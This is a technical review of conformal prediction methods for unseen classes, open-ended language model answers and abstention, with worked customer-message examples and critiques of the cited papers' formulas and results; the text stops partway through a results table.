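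Allowing for unknown classes has little effect on the ordinary labels when there turn out to be no unknown classes and the known ones are few. The original sorter has four categories and 999 labelled messages. At most four categories can appear exactly once in the data, so the p-value for a new class is never above 5/1,000. If the company sets alpha_unseen to 0.005, the joker never appears, and the ordinary labels are left with an alpha of 0.095 instead of 0.1. With thousands of products, setting alpha_unseen high enough to guarantee that the joker never appears would use up the whole of alpha.

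Most users won't know in advance how to divide alpha. Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation. They try many divisions on parts of the labelled data held out in turn, and pick the one that minimizes a score combining set size and the jokers used on known classes. This tuning is a heuristic that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof requires the user to fix the division before looking at the data. A similar problem arises when an analyst chooses both a model and a threshold with the same calibration examples.

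Adding up the three budgets also makes the method conservative. The proof gives no upper limit on coverage, so the sets may be larger than the target requires.

### What happened on simulated data and faces

Both main experiments used tuned budgets, so they test the heuristic as well as the theory. The classifier was a simple one based on the five nearest labelled examples.

The first experiment drew 2,000 labelled examples from a Dirichlet process, with concentrations from 0 to 1,000 and a target coverage of 90%. As new classes became more common, the coverage of the ordinary sets fell further below the target, while the sets with a joker still met it. At a concentration of 1,000, a third of the test cases belong to a new class, so a method without a joker cannot cover more than 67% of them.

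Xie and colleagues found that their method used the joker sparingly, mostly where new classes were common. Some use is unavoidable, because if a third of cases belong to new classes and at most a tenth of sets may miss the true class, at least 23% of all sets must contain the joker. The version that used familiarity included it least often. Breaking ties among one-offs at random was only slightly better than the plain formula.

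The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Xie and colleagues sampled 2,000 of these people, set a target of 80% coverage and varied the number of labelled photographs from 2,000 to 6,000. The ordinary sets missed the target when there were few labelled photographs, while the sets with a joker always met it. A rough calculation explains why. If everyone had the same number of photographs in the collection, about 37% of the people would have none among 2,000 labelled ones, which is more than the 20% of misses allowed. With 6,000, about 5% would have none.

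In both experiments, coverage of the rarest classes was also higher than with ordinary sets. However, that group includes both new classes and classes that appeared once in the data, so the improvement could come partly from the latter.

Much of the reduction in set size came from the data split. A random split puts the only example of some classes in the calibration set, so the model can't learn those classes. Xie and colleagues put every such example in the training set, then reweighted the calibration scores because the calibration examples were no longer exchangeable with the test cases. The sets became substantially smaller and still met the target. The overall guarantee still holds, but coverage of rare classes may suffer.

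### CP-POL and the limits of novelty detection

*CP-POL + PPI* (Ngnie, 2026) presents CP-POL, a method that builds an ordinary prediction set from the known classes and returns it unless it is empty. If the set is empty, CP-POL computes a novelty score, equal to one minus the model's highest probability. It outputs "NOVEL" if the score is above a second threshold, and the model's top label otherwise.

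CP-POL therefore never puts "NOVEL" beside an ordinary label, and it misses a new class whenever the model is moderately sure of a wrong answer. The journalist's interview request got a set of two wrong labels, so CP-POL would not flag it. With four categories, the top probability is at least 0.25, so the novelty score is at most 0.75. The sorter's conformal threshold is 0.80, so the sorter could never flag anything.

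Ngnie gives a lower bound on overall coverage:

coverage ≥ (share known × (1 − alpha)) + (share new × share of new cases above the novelty threshold)

If 6% of cases are new, the detection rate is 15% and alpha is 0.1, the bound is 85.5%. Ngnie states the bound for any novelty threshold, but it requires the threshold to be at least as high as the conformal threshold, because a case with a non-empty set can't get the output "NOVEL", whatever its score.

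The achievable detection rate depends on the data, and Ngnie proves that without further assumptions it may be no better than chance. The proof compares two worlds with identical inputs. In the first, every message concerns a kettle that is in the labelled data. In the second, a random 6% of the same messages concern a new model of kettle, and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the rest. Any detector that works from the text will flag the same share of messages in both worlds. If it flags 30%, it raises false alarms on 30% of the messages in the first world and misses 70% of the new-product messages in the second. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

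As Ngnie words the theorem, the detector is incorrect with probability at least one half, which is too strong when new classes are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 6% of the messages in the second world. The argument does hold, however, for the two error rates.

The method can detect new classes if they tend to have higher novelty scores than known ones. In the best case, both thresholds stay below the score of every new-class input, and the method catches them all. A weaker assumption is that high scores are more common among new classes by some factor. If they are at least three times as common, a threshold that flags 5% of known cases will flag at least 15% of new ones.

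Results on real images were similar. Ngnie removed 20 of the 100 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, trained a classifier on the other 80 and aimed to flag 5% of photographs from those 80. CP-POL flagged 13.6% of photographs from the removed classes, or 15.1% with a different novelty score. It covered the 80 known classes about 86% of the time, which Ngnie counts as a success despite the 90% target. If a fifth of the test photographs came from removed classes, overall coverage would be about 71%. The other conformal methods in the comparison have no symbol for a new class, so they flagged none of these photographs.

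In simulations with clearly separated scores, CP-POL flagged every new-class case. With no separation, it flagged 5.2% of them, the same as the share of known-class cases it missed.

None of this contradicts Xie and colleagues' guarantee, which doesn't depend on recognising which messages are new. Ngnie's theorem concerns what a detector can learn from the inputs alone, whereas Xie and colleagues' method uses the labels to count one-off products and sets the number of jokers from that count. In Ngnie's second world, the familiarity score would be pure noise, so the joker would go into a random half of the sets in the product example. Coverage would still hold, but a joker in a set would give staff no information about that particular message.

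### A new class or an outlier

Counting one-offs works only if new classes come from the same population as the labelled data. The CIFAR-100 experiment breaks that condition by deliberately removing classes from the labelled data. Each of the 80 known classes has hundreds of photographs, so there are no one-offs, and the p-value for a new class is always 1/(n + 1). Unless alpha_unseen were smaller than that, the joker would never appear, and the method would miss every photograph from the removed classes. This would not contradict the theorem, which requires the test cases to be exchangeable with the labelled data.

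Xie and colleagues make the same distinction between their problem and outlier detection. They define a new class as one that has not yet appeared in the sample, while an outlier comes from a different distribution. If the company has sold a certain egg timer for years and receives the first complaint about it today, that complaint belongs to a new class, and the classes that appear only once in the old data indicate how often this happens. If the company launched the egg timer last week, counts from last year's messages cannot predict how many customers will write about it. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether the message could just as easily have appeared among the labelled ones.

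*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) allows the training and test data to have different distributions, and uses unlabelled test data along with the labelled training data. *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes* (Wang and Qiao, 2023) treats a class that never appeared in training as out-of-distribution data.

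Unlabelled messages can also help to estimate how common new classes have become. Ngnie proposes a lower bound that compares the novelty scores of calibration cases with those of a recent unlabelled pool. As printed, the formula gives a positive number only if the recent scores are lower, which is the opposite of what new classes should cause. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a usable version:

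share new ≥ 1 − (share of recent cases below a given score ÷ share of calibration cases below it)

Suppose 90% of calibration messages score below some value, but only 85% of this month's messages do. Then, ignoring sampling error, at least 5.6% of this month's messages are about new products. This assumes that messages about the old products still get the same scores. If customers start describing an existing kettle in new words, the estimate will count some of their messages as being about new products.

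## Covering answers a language model has not produced

Suppose the company stops sorting messages and has a language model write answers to customers' questions. The company no longer has a list of labels to score, because any text could be an answer. The usual substitute is to sample several answers to each question from the model and build the prediction set from them. If the sampled answers include a correct one for only 65% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever the threshold.

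This ceiling is often far below the usual targets. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage averaged 65% across 30 combinations of model and question set. It was 37% for the small model Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions.

More sampling helps only when the model has some chance of getting the question right. If each answer were independently right 30% of the time, seven answers would include a right one more than 90% of the time. But in one of Azizi's examples, Qwen3-8B was asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. It answered Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times, and never gave the right answer, Amsterdam. A larger model helps a little. With the same number of samples, Qwen3-8B produced the right answer for 61% of 2,104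 questions and Qwen3-32B for 66%.

### Earlier methods and their fallback

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the rules for sampling answers from the model. The method draws one answer at a time, discards it if it looks poor or too similar to an earlier one, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. It uses labelled questions to set the three thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. In the experiments, it could draw at most 20 answers per question. If no combination of thresholds passes the statistical test for the target error rate, the method abstains on the whole task or returns every possible answer. The paper reports results only for error rates that the method could achieve.

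A later variant, SCOPE-Gen, draws all its answers first and then filters them, with a separate calibration for each step. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach designed it to save experts' time (*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, 2024). For radiology reports, it needed about 4 correctness checks per calibration example, compared with 20 for CLM. A calibration example with no acceptable answer gets an infinite score. If there are too many of these, the method rejects the calibration, which Kladny and colleagues equate with returning the entire output space. At a target of 70% coverage, rejection occurred in 20% of their runs on radiology reports.

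Both methods therefore already have a way to return "it could be anything", but a failed calibration triggers it for every question at once.

### The "everything else" label

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, make this choice separately for each question. Their method, CPQ, adds a catch-all label, EE ("everything else"), defined as every answer not among the samples. EE covers unsampled answers in the same way that the joker covers new classes.

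CPQ aims to minimise the average over questions of

λ × (1 if the set contains EE, otherwise 0) + number of sampled answers in the set

while keeping coverage at 1 − alpha or higher and the average number of samples within a budget. The penalty λ is very large, so the method avoids EE first and shortens the lists second.

The scores follow from treating this as a shopping problem. Each candidate contributes its probability of being right and costs 1, or λ if the candidate is EE. The cheapest way to reach the coverage target is to take candidates in order of probability per unit of cost until the target is met. When λ is large enough, EE offers less per unit of cost than any sampled answer, so it always comes last. Noorani and colleagues encode this order in two scores:

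- for a sampled answer, 1 minus its probability, which lies between 0 and 1
- for EE, 2 minus the missing mass, which lies between 1 and 2

The missing mass is the probability that the right answer is not among the samples. CPQ estimates it with the Good-Turing estimate, which here is the number of answers that came up exactly once divided by the number of samples.

The optimality proof assumes that the model produces each answer as often as that answer is right. Real models don't do this, as the museum question shows. The coverage guarantee doesn't need this assumption, but a poor estimate of the missing mass will put EE in the wrong sets.

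### When to stop sampling

CPQ also decides how many answers to draw for each question. Each new sample reduces the missing mass by less than the one before. If the next sample would reduce it more for one question than for another, moving a sample from the second question to the first lowers the total missing mass. The best policy therefore samples each question until the expected reduction falls to a common threshold, which the company sets to match its budget.

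Noorani and colleagues estimate the reduction from the next sample as

2 × N2 ÷ t²

where t is the number of samples so far and N2 is the number of answers that have come up exactly twice. To see why, take an answer with probability p. The next sample reduces the missing mass through this answer by p²(1 − p)^t on average. The chance that the answer comes up exactly twice in t + 2 samples is the same expression multiplied by (t + 2)(t + 1)/2. Adding over all answers turns these chances into the expected number of answers seen twice, and dividing by the multiplier gives roughly the formula above.

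The printed algorithm reverses the inequality that the theorem in the same paper requires. It treats the change in missing mass as a negative number and samples until that number is at or below a negative threshold, so it would stop when the next sample is most useful. Even the corrected rule needs a minimum number of samples, because after one draw no answer can have appeared twice, which makes the estimated reduction zero.

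### One question worked by hand

A customer asks which filter fits a certain kettle. After ten samples, the model has answered F2 five times, F3 twice, and F1, F5 and F7 once each. One answer has come up exactly twice, so the estimated reduction in missing mass from an eleventh sample is 2 × 1 ÷ 100, or 0.02. If the company's threshold is 0.022, sampling stops. Three answers came up once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10. The five sampled answers share the remaining 0.7 in proportion to their counts.

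| Candidate | Times sampled | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| F3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| F1, F5, F7 | 1 each | 0.07 each | 0.93 each |
| EE | – | 0.30 | 1.70 |

The paper's experiments use this sharing procedure. Its theory also gives a Good-Turing formula for answers already seen, but the formula works badly with so few samples. It estimates the probability of an answer seen five times from the number of answers seen six times. No answer here was seen six times, so F2, which was seen five times, would get a probability of zero.

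The threshold comes from 99 calibration questions whose right answers the staff know. Each question contributes the score of its right answer if the model produced that answer, and the score of EE otherwise. Suppose the model produced the right answer for 64 questions and missed it for 35. The 64 scores are at most 1 and the other 35 are at least 1, so with alpha at 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score overall, or the 26th smallest of the 35.

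If that score is 1.75, the set for the kettle question contains all five filters and EE. If it is 1.60, the set contains only the five filters. A threshold of 0.90 would leave only F2 and F3 in the set, but the threshold can be below 1 only if the model produces the right answer for at least 90 of the 99 questions.

When sampling finds the right answer often enough to meet the target, CPQ shortens the sets and almost never uses EE. Otherwise, every set includes every sampled answer, however unlikely, and CPQ only determines which sets also get EE.

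In the second mode, if the samples contain the right answer for 65% of questions and the target coverage is 90%, at least 25% of sets must include EE. Reaching this minimum requires an estimate that identifies exactly the questions whose right answer is missing. If the estimate were pure noise, about 71% of sets would have to include EE, because 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.71 is about 0.90.

### What EE means once it is in the set

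Because EE always enters last, a set that contains EE also contains every sampled answer. Together they make up every possible answer, so the set is certain to include the right one but rules nothing out. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is trivial for such a question, and they penalise EE for this reason.

In the June 2025 version of the paper, they also remove the sampled answers from any set that contains EE. They argue that EE already accounts for the rest of the label space, so listing more answers brings no benefit. For the kettle question, staff would then see only EE.

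Whether the removal is sound depends on what EE means. Under the paper's definition, EE covers only answers that were not sampled, so a set with EE alone excludes F2 and is a miss if F2 is the right filter. In the example with a useless estimate, 71% of sets contain EE. After the removal, those sets would be right only when the model had not produced the right answer, and total coverage would fall from 90% to about 44%.

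If EE means "anything not listed", the removal keeps coverage at 90%, because a set containing only EE still includes every possible answer. But EE is then a catch-all label that makes any set containing it correct, and it gives staff no more information than "I don't know" would. The experiments are consistent with this meaning, since they count every set with EE as covered.

Keeping the sampled answers would be more useful in practice, because the model produced F2 in half of its attempts and an employee looking for the right filter would probably want to start there.

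The NeurIPS version omits the argument for removing answers, but its results suggest that the practice continued. When Noorani and colleagues raised the target from 60% to 80% on SimpleQA with GPT-4o, the share of sets with EE rose from 4% to 40%, while the average number of listed answers fell from 3.5 to 1.7. With the same samples, a higher threshold can only add answers to a list unless a separate step removes them.

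### Results against the earlier methods

The main comparison used three tasks: naming a shape from drawing commands, working out dates, and solving school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3 8B answered 250 prompts for each of the first two tasks, and Mixtral 8x7B answered 300 from GSM8K. The figures are averages over 50 random splits, with half of the prompts used for calibration and half for testing.

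Neither earlier method has an EE label, so Noorani and colleagues added one to both. They then set CPQ's stopping threshold so that it used as many samples on average as the earlier methods. The last column of the table is coverage minus the share of sets with EE. This is the share of questions for which the set contained the right answer and still ruled something out.

| Task and target | Method | Coverage | Sets with EE | Right answer listed, no EE |
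|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | CLM | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Arithmetic, 95% | CLM | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | CLM | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 46% |

CPQ used EE least on all three tasks, but the rates varied a lot across splits. On the arithmetic problems, CPQ averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and SCOPE-Gen averaged 61% with a standard deviation of 26 points.

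A set without EE isn't necessarily reliable. On the shapes task, 93% of CPQ's sets had no EE, but about 42% of those missed the right answer, because the target allowed 40% of all sets to miss it. On the arithmetic problems, about 6% of the sets without EE missed the right answer.

The size of CPQ's lead depends on the target. On the arithmetic problems at 80%, neither CPQ nor SCOPE-Gen used EE at all. On the harder tasks at 90%, most of the lead over CLM disappeared:

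| Task at a 90% target | CLM: coverage, EE | SCOPE-Gen: coverage, EE | CPQ: coverage, EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 88%, 77% | 95%, 93% | 90%, 76% |
| Dates | 84%, 63% | 96%, 92% | 90%, 72% |

CLM used EE less often than CPQ did for dates, but it fell six points short of the target. When a model rarely produces the right answer, no calibration can avoid using EE for most questions.

### Whether the comparison is fair

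The equal sampling budget is a point in its favour. In the additional tests, including those at 90%, Noorani and colleagues even limited CPQ to the smaller of the two earlier methods' budgets.

The choice of measure favours CPQ, which is designed entirely to keep EE out of sets, whereas Kladny and colleagues wanted to reduce correctness checks, and Quach and colleagues avoided targets that their method couldn't reach. Noorani and colleagues say only that they enlarged the output space of the two methods and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, so it is unclear exactly when the modified methods return EE. If a failed calibration put EE in every set, a few bad splits could account for much of the difference.

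CLM's guarantee is also stricter than CPQ's. It limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leaves coverage below the target, while CPQ's coverage is an average over calibration sets. The stricter guarantee probably doesn't explain CLM's heavy use of EE, because it would normally lead to larger sets and higher coverage, and CLM's coverage in the table is slightly below each target.

Comparing CPQ with simpler versions of itself avoids most of these problems. On SimpleQA with GPT-4o, a basic method with a fixed number of samples put EE in 16% of sets at a 60% target. Choosing the number of samples for each question reduced this to 11%, and adding CPQ's scores reduced it to 4%. At an 80% target, the three figures were 48%, 41% and 40%. The scores made almost no difference at the higher target, where EE was more common.

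### Grouping answers by meaning

The counts depend on which answers are treated as the same. Suppose the five answers naming F2 had each worded it differently, such as "F2" and "the F2 cartridge", and the software failed to match them. Eight answers would then appear once each, raising the missing mass from 0.3 to 0.8. The score of EE would drop from 1.7 to 1.2, and EE would enter many more sets even though the model had been fairly consistent.

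Noorani and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to judge whether each of two answers implied the other. The answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule can group a correct answer with an incorrect one. For example, "hexagon" implies "polygon", and "polygon" doesn't contradict "hexagon", so the two may end up in one group even when only "hexagon" is correct. Each new answer also joins the first group with a match, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

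The choice of grouping method hardly mattered in a test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Across four methods, 42% to 44% of sets included EE at an 80% target, and 8% to 10% did at a 60% target. But trivia answers are usually a name or a date, and longer answers leave far more room for disagreement about which ones count as the same.

### A less favourable test in 2026

Azizi tested CPQ's scores on a wider range of questions, using 29 pairings of a model with a question set and a fixed 50 answers per question. The samples contained the right answer about 65% of the time. CPQ's calibration put the catch-all label in 85% of sets on average, and in every set for 24 of the 29 pairings. Coverage was 99% against a target of 90%, so the method used the label far more than it needed to.

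The Good-Turing estimate was the weak point. When Azizi paired a random question whose right answer was missing with one whose right answer was present, the estimate ranked the first higher only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. The estimate measures how likely the model is to say something new, not how likely it is to be wrong. For the museum question, no answer came up exactly once, so the estimated missing mass was zero and EE got the highest possible score, 2.

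Such cases probably explain the overuse. If more than about 10% of calibration questions lack both the right answer and any one-off answers, the threshold becomes 2 and every set includes EE.

Azizi trained a different detector on 15 features, including the sizes of the largest groups of answers, how much the answers varied, and the share of refusals. The detector ranked the pairs correctly 78% of the time. With it, 46% of sets got the label and coverage was 92%, a large improvement. But the right answer was already among the samples for 43% of the sets with the label.

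The test is limited because it did not reproduce CPQ's rule for when to stop sampling, and it drew the 50 answers from five rewordings of each question instead of repeatedly from one prompt. The detector also had an advantage because it learned from other combinations, which could include the same questions answered by a different model.

### Living with the ceiling instead

Other work from 2026 keeps null labels out of the set and states the limit on coverage explicitly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that sets of sampled answers can be valid only if the target coverage is below the share of calibration questions with a correct sample. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) expresses the same limit as the smallest meaningful error rate, alpha. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) includes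 questions without a correct sample in the calibration.

The split of the miss rate in *MiRD* applies here too. If sampling doesn't produce the right answer for 35% of questions, a filter that shortens the lists can't recover any of those answers. If the company accepts 40% misses in total, the filter may remove the right answer for about 7.7% of the remaining questions.

Azizi's main proposal is to predict from the question alone whether the model will produce the right answer, and to calibrate only on questions that pass this check. Let ρ be the share of passing questions for which the model still fails to produce the right answer. Coverage among passing questions lies between 1 − alpha − ρ and 1 − ρ. In the experiments with a learned predictor, this coverage averaged 74%, compared with 65% for all questions, but was still well short of 90%. The company would also need another way to answer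 the questions that didn't pass.

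## Abstaining when the set is empty or has several labels

A company can also abstain without adding a label to its list, by acting only when the prediction set contains exactly one label and sending every other message to staff. The error rate among answered messages is then at most alpha divided by the fraction of messages answered. With two classes, the company can get the actual error rate instead of a bound.

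### The error rate of singletons

Suppose the company sorts messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so every other miss is a wrong singleton. From this, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive

error among singletons = (alpha − share of empty sets) ÷ share of singletons

With alpha at 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true label. If 20 sets are empty, 600 are singletons and 380 have both labels, the empty sets account for 20 misses and the singletons for the other 80. The singletons are then wrong 13.3% of the time, although coverage is 90%. Their error rate would be below 10% only if more than a tenth of the abstentions came from empty sets, which here means more than 40 of the 400.

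The company can estimate this rate for any large batch without any true labels, because it only has to count the empty sets and singletons. The estimate is only approximately unbiased, because it is a ratio of two random counts, though Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call it unbiased. They also found it noisy when alpha is large, since many sets are then empty and few are singletons.

The same count works for groups the company can see, such as messages in French, if it calibrates each group separately. It does not work for truly urgent messages, because nobody knows how many of them got empty sets. The cautious assumption is that none did, which gives the highest possible error rate.

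### Earlier formulas and small calibration sets

Linusson and colleagues (2016) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2019) had already used this formula. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues object that it is exact only in an online setting, where the true label arrives after each prediction and is added to the data for the next one. Both earlier papers used a fixed calibration set. The long-run miss rate can then be above alpha, so their error rates are approximately right only when the calibration set is large.

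*Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) uses a different formula. It divides the expected number of misses by the number of sets with at most one label, which gives 100/620, or 16.1%, in the example above. Their classifier answers all 620 messages, using the most plausible label when the set is empty. The formula counts all 20 answers for empty sets as wrong, so it overstates the error whenever some are right. The true rate lies between 12.9% and 16.1%, and the two formulas agree when no set is empty.

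For a fixed calibration set, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues build the sets with a stricter error rate:

stricter alpha = alpha − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2h)

Here h is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the company would build its sets with an alpha of 0.061 and could be 95% confident that they miss at most 10% of the time. If 1% of these sets were empty and 50% were singletons, the singletons would be wrong at most (0.10 − 0.01)/0.50, or 18%, of the time. The paper's formula has the stricter alpha, 0.061, in the numerator instead of 0.10, which would give about 10%. That is too low, because the proof only limits the miss rate to 0.10.

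This correction needs at least 150 calibration messages. The company has only 99, which makes the square root 0.123, larger than alpha. Using the exact Beta distribution of the coverage is less conservative. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the miss rate is at or below 10% for about 97% of calibration sets.

### Error-reject curves

Changing alpha changes both the error rate of the singletons and the share of cases on which the system abstains. An error-reject curve plots one against the other. In binary classification, as alpha rises from zero, sets with both labels become singletons, so the system abstains less. As alpha rises further, singletons become empty sets, so it abstains more. The same abstention rate can therefore occur at two values of alpha, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise using the smaller one, which has the lower error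 rate.

The curve also shows which abstention rates cannot be achieved. On a dataset of chemicals, with a simple nearest-neighbour method, at most about 40% of sets were singletons at any alpha. A user who wanted abstentions on at most half of the chemicals would have needed a different model or score. On a dataset of spam emails, very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only with more abstentions than a user would accept.

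A company can plot the curve for its own unlabelled messages, but it should be wary of choosing the lowest point. The estimates are noisy, so the lowest one is likely to underestimate the true value.

### Whether an empty set means a novel input

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection, because no label fits. If this distinction were reliable, the company could send ambiguous messages to a clerk and novel ones to whoever maintains the list of categories.

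With the most common score, one minus the label's probability, the size of the set is not a reliable sign of whether an input is ambiguous. Suppose there are two classes, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.7 to enter the set. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the set is empty, even though people would call the input ambiguous. If the required probability were 0.4, the same input would get both labels.

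Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that empty sets and sets with both labels cannot occur together here, even if each class has its own threshold. Empty sets require the two thresholds to add up to more than 1, while sets with both labels require them to add up to 1 or less. The earlier example with 20 empty sets and 380 two-label sets therefore requires a different kind of score.

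The score can depend on the distance to the nearest known example with the same label, as it did in the experiment on chemicals. A chemical far from every known one gets a high score for both labels, so its empty set may well mean that it is unusual. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman treat empty sets as a useful feature in *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), while Sadinle and colleagues try to remove them.

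A novel input can also get a set that is not empty, as the journalist's interview request did.

### Empty sets from a loose target

Sadinle and colleagues call the inputs that get an empty set the null region. Anomalies are one cause, but the region also appears when the classes are easy to separate or the target error rate is high. In their example with three overlapping classes, the null region shrank as the coverage required for each class rose from 80% to 90%. At 95% it disappeared, and more inputs got several labels.

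An accurate model can produce empty sets because it has to discard correct answers to miss as often as the target allows. Johansson and colleagues tested a random forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. Its top label was right 96.8% of the time. At alpha = 0.1, the sets left out the true label 10.5% of the time and had 0.906 labels on average, so at least 9.4% of them were empty.

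The model's top label would have been right for most of these empty sets. In 1,000 cases, the top label would be wrong about 32 times. If no set had both labels, about 94 sets were empty and 11 singletons were wrong, so the top label would have been wrong for about 21 of the empty sets and right for the other 73. Abstaining on the empty sets cut the error rate from 3.2% to about 1.2% on the remaining cases. This is useful, but it is another form of Chow's reject rule and does not show whether a case is novel.

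A better model can produce more empty sets. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, a decision tree with 89.8% accuracy had an average set size of 1.010 at alpha = 0.1. A random forest with 95.2% accuracy had an average of 0.917, so at least 8.3% of its sets were empty. A company that upgraded its model without changing alpha might see more abstentions and wrongly conclude that its customers had started writing about new topics.

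### Forcing every set to have a label

The simplest remedy is to put the model's top label into each empty set. This can only raise coverage, because an empty set never contains the true label. In the breast tumour example, coverage would rise from about 90% to about 97%, and the system would never abstain.

Filling empty sets can raise or lower the error rate among answered cases. In the example with 1,000 messages, filling the 20 empty sets adds 20 answers to the 600 singletons. If more than 13.3% of the new answers are wrong, the error rate rises, even though coverage has improved.

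Sadinle and colleagues prefer a second method when there are more than two classes. It lowers the classes' probability thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the class whose lower threshold adds the fewest labels overall. It stops when the thresholds add up to 1 or less, because every input must then have at least one label whose probability meets its threshold.

The method was tested on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, with a target of 95% coverage for each digit. Some sets were empty at first. After the thresholds were lowered, coverage was 98% and the sets had 1.27 labels on average. Many of the images that went from no label to several were ambiguous even to a person, so giving them a single label would have hidden real doubt. For a company that acts only on single-label sets, this method is safer because it still abstains on such images.

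### More than two classes

With four categories, a set of two or three labels can also miss the true label, so the singleton formula gives an upper limit on the error rate instead of an exact rate. If 10 of the 80 misses outside the empty sets are in sets with two or three labels, the 600 singletons have 70 errors, or 11.7%. The company needs labelled messages to find out how many misses are in these larger sets.

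Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest building a separate yes-or-no model for each category. This restores the exact formula for each model, but two models may both output yes for the same message, so the company needs another rule to combine the outputs.

*Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) starts from the abstention rate instead. For a given rate, its method estimates the accuracy of the remaining answers, or the recall, the share of a class's members that the classifier finds. The paper reports reliable estimates on six datasets. The method suits a company whose staff can read 300 of its 1,000 daily messages and that wants to know how good the classifier's answers for the other 700 will be.

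### Guarantees for the sets a company keeps

Estimating the error rate may show that it is too high but does not lower it. In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) instead present a method that limits the false coverage rate, the expected share of the sets the user keeps that miss the true label. The user defines which sets are informative, for example those with at most one label or those that exclude a certain class. Any subset of an informative set must also count as informative.

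The first procedure, InfoSP, lowers alpha until it keeps enough sets for the number of errors it allows. Suppose 600 of 1,000 messages have sets with at most one label at alpha = 0.1.

1. Multiply alpha by the share of sets kept, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and rebuild the sets at that level. They get larger, so perhaps only 500 still have at most one label.
2. Repeat with the new share. At 0.05, perhaps 460 remain, and at 0.046, perhaps 450.
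3. Stop when the number no longer changes. If all 450 remain at 0.045, keep them.

At an error rate of 0.045, about 45 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. Even if the company keeps all 45 among its 450, only 10% of the kept sets are wrong. This arithmetic isn't a proof, because the number of sets kept depends on the same calibration data as the sets, but Gazin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. They also fill any empty set with its top label, which can only reduce the number of misses.

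One test used photographs of birds, cats and dogs and kept only sets with at most two of the three labels. With ordinary conformal sets at alpha = 0.1, the error rate among the kept sets was about 50% above the target. InfoSP kept fewer sets and met the target. A second procedure, InfoSCOP, first removes cases that are unlikely to get an informative set. It brought no benefit for this task, but it kept more useful sets when the aim was to exclude a class.

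With two classes, InfoSP uses nearly all of the allowed error. Gazin and colleagues show that, for suitable batch sizes, the false coverage rate is exactly

alpha × (1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1))

where n is the number of calibration examples and p is the probability that the model ranks the true label second. With 99 examples and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this is almost exactly 10%. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, it is 6.3%.

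The procedure needs a whole batch of messages, so it cannot decide on each one as it arrives. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate averaged over batches, and a batch with nothing kept counts as having no errors. If the system often keeps nothing, the average error rate in the other batches can be above alpha.

### Getting more singletons

Most scores aim for small sets on average, which is the wrong goal for a company that hands over a message whether its set has two labels or four. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a score, SOCOP, that aims to minimise

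share of sets with more than one label + λ × average set size

This rule penalizes the first extra label much more than later ones. The message about the shoes has probabilities of 0.55 for billing, 0.38 for returns, 0.04 for delivery and 0.03 for technical support. With λ = 0.1, adding returns to billing incurs a penalty of 1.1 and gains 0.38 of probability, a ratio of 2.89 per unit of probability. Adding returns and delivery together incurs a penalty of 1.2 and gains 0.42, a ratio of 2.86. Because the pair has the lower ratio, both labels get a score of 2.86 and enter the set together. If the threshold is below 2.86, the set contains only billing.

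If λ is zero, only singletons matter, so the method returns the top label when its probability is high enough and the full list of labels otherwise. If λ is very large, the method becomes the ordinary one that minimises average set size.

The results below are for 95% coverage. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, TissueMNIST has eight types of kidney cell, and MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, which Llama-3.1-8B answered. Each table entry gives the share of prediction sets with exactly one label and the average set size.

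| Task | Smallest average size | SOCOP | Singletons only (λ = 0) |
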